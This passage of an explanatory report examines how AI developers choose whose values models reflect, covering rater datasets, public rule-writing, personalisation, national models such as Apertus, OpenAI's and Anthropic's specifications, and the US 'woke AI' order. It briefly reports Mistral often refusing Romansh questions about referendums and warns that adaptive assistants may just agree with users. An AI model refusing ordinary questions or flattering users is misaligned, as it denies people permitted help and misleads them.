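| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 66% | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

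The raters lived in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They explained their choice in 44 per cent of the comparisons, and their explanations can help separate values from style. With ten or more raters on a prompt, developers can also see whether people are divided instead of relying on one person's choice.

Such data is expensive. Zhang and colleagues paid raters between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education, and also had to train them and check their work. Recruiting a varied group of raters achieves little if developers combine all their choices into one reward model, because tuning can turn a 60 to 40 split among raters into near-unanimity in the model's answers.

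Recruiting raters by age, gender and ethnicity may also miss much of the disagreement, since two women of the same age and ethnicity can disagree completely about euthanasia. Sorensen grouped raters by the values their judgments implied, and these groups predicted people's judgments far better than the same number of demographic groups did.

### Public input

Companies can also ask the public to help write the rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. About half of the ideas in the resulting document matched Anthropic's existing guidelines. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality.

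This gives ordinary people a say before training instead of after it, but the organisers kept only the rules that won support across different groups of voters. That is a sensible way to find common ground, but it leaves out the questions that divide people most. A public document written this way would be unlikely to take a position on euthanasia. The company still decides whom to invite and whether to use the result. Voting on wording is of little use unless everyone has to read the same text.

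### Personalisation

A model that adapts to each user avoids having to find one answer for everybody. Ziems and colleagues point out that most users have little influence over how companies design models, but that features such as personal memory give them some. Sorensen's work suggests that a system might adapt to a person's values by summarising their earlier judgments in a short written profile. The profile keeps more than 70 per cent of the information in those judgments that is useful for predicting new ones. Since it is ordinary text, the person could read and correct it.

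A model that adapts too well may simply agree with its user, and Dhingra warns that recommendations can narrow until people see only what they already like. An assistant that learns slowly may also keep attributing to users opinions they have given up. If the model guesses a person's values from her name or dialect, it will stereotype her, and if it learns them from her conversations, a company ends up with a record of her religion and politics. Adapting to someone's wording preferences is much less risky. An assistant does little harm by remembering that someone writes "colour" and dislikes bullet points, even when it is wrong.

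### National models

Some countries have built their own models. In 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, whose training data is public and covers many languages, including Romansh. The case for such models is strongest on language, because a small language may matter little to a foreign company. Mistral, for example, often refused to answer the Romansh questions about Swiss referendums.

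The case for national models is weaker on values. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, people's preferences among replies to everyday requests varied widely within each country, so a national average would still fit many people badly. National surveys do find differences between countries on subjects such as religion, where a national model might serve the majority better but minorities worse. A national model could also let the government decide what the nation's values are. China's 2023 rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek-R1's answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than GPT-4o's in both English and Chinese.

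### What developers' rules say

OpenAI replaced its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists the new version's five underlying values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. This puts the user's values first in most conversations but leaves the outer limits to the company. OpenAI also says it wants AI that more people can "help shape".

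Under the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should follow relevant social norms, which raises the question of whose norms apply. A nurse's professional norms differ depending on whether their country permits euthanasia, and a model may not know which country the nurse is in. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in philosophy to the previous one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on difficult cases.

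*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped most of its rules on style. This fits the view that users should decide how a model words its answers. But a model without written style rules still has a style, and the training data and reward model will determine it if the document doesn't.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares Claude to a judge or civil servant who serves people with deep disagreements. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, avoid loaded terms and keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. It should not present settled facts as disputed. On euthanasia, this approach is close to Overton pluralism, but it doesn't settle whether "assisted dying" or "assisted suicide" is the loaded term.

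### The US order on "woke AI"

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order applies only to government purchases and says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

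The exception for visible judgments is a version of the view that developers should declare their values. A company can meet this part of the order by disclosing documents such as its written specifications or the standing instructions it gives the model. The rest of the order takes a side, since it names one ideology and no others, which is hard to reconcile with neutrality. It cites an image model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers, which is a factual error that people of any politics can recognise. But it also lists the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of the problem, and people disagree about whether those concepts describe something real.

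The order was still in force in late 2026, though agencies apply it in different ways. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued instructions for agencies in a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memo omits the words "such as DEI" from the second principle. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and it will lapse in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Companies must supply basic documents about a model and a way for users to report violations. Agencies may also ask for bias test results and details of any changes a company made to satisfy a foreign government. Hickok (2026) objects that the memo lets companies evaluate themselves and does little to check existing contracts.

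The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, has since softened its contract terms. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the new clause, mandatory from 19 October 2026, drops most references to "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments. Companies must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models put accuracy and objectivity first. The Pentagon has kept closer to the original wording. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes a 20 October memo in which the Pentagon calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory and provides standard contract language.

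Under the softened clause, the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that critics say has no clear meaning. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that officials could label whatever they dislike as ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology also sees some room for political pressure, but much less than in earlier drafts. For example, an official who opposes euthanasia could report a government chatbot as ideological for calling it "assisted dying" in a summary of state laws, and an official who supports it could object to "assisted suicide".
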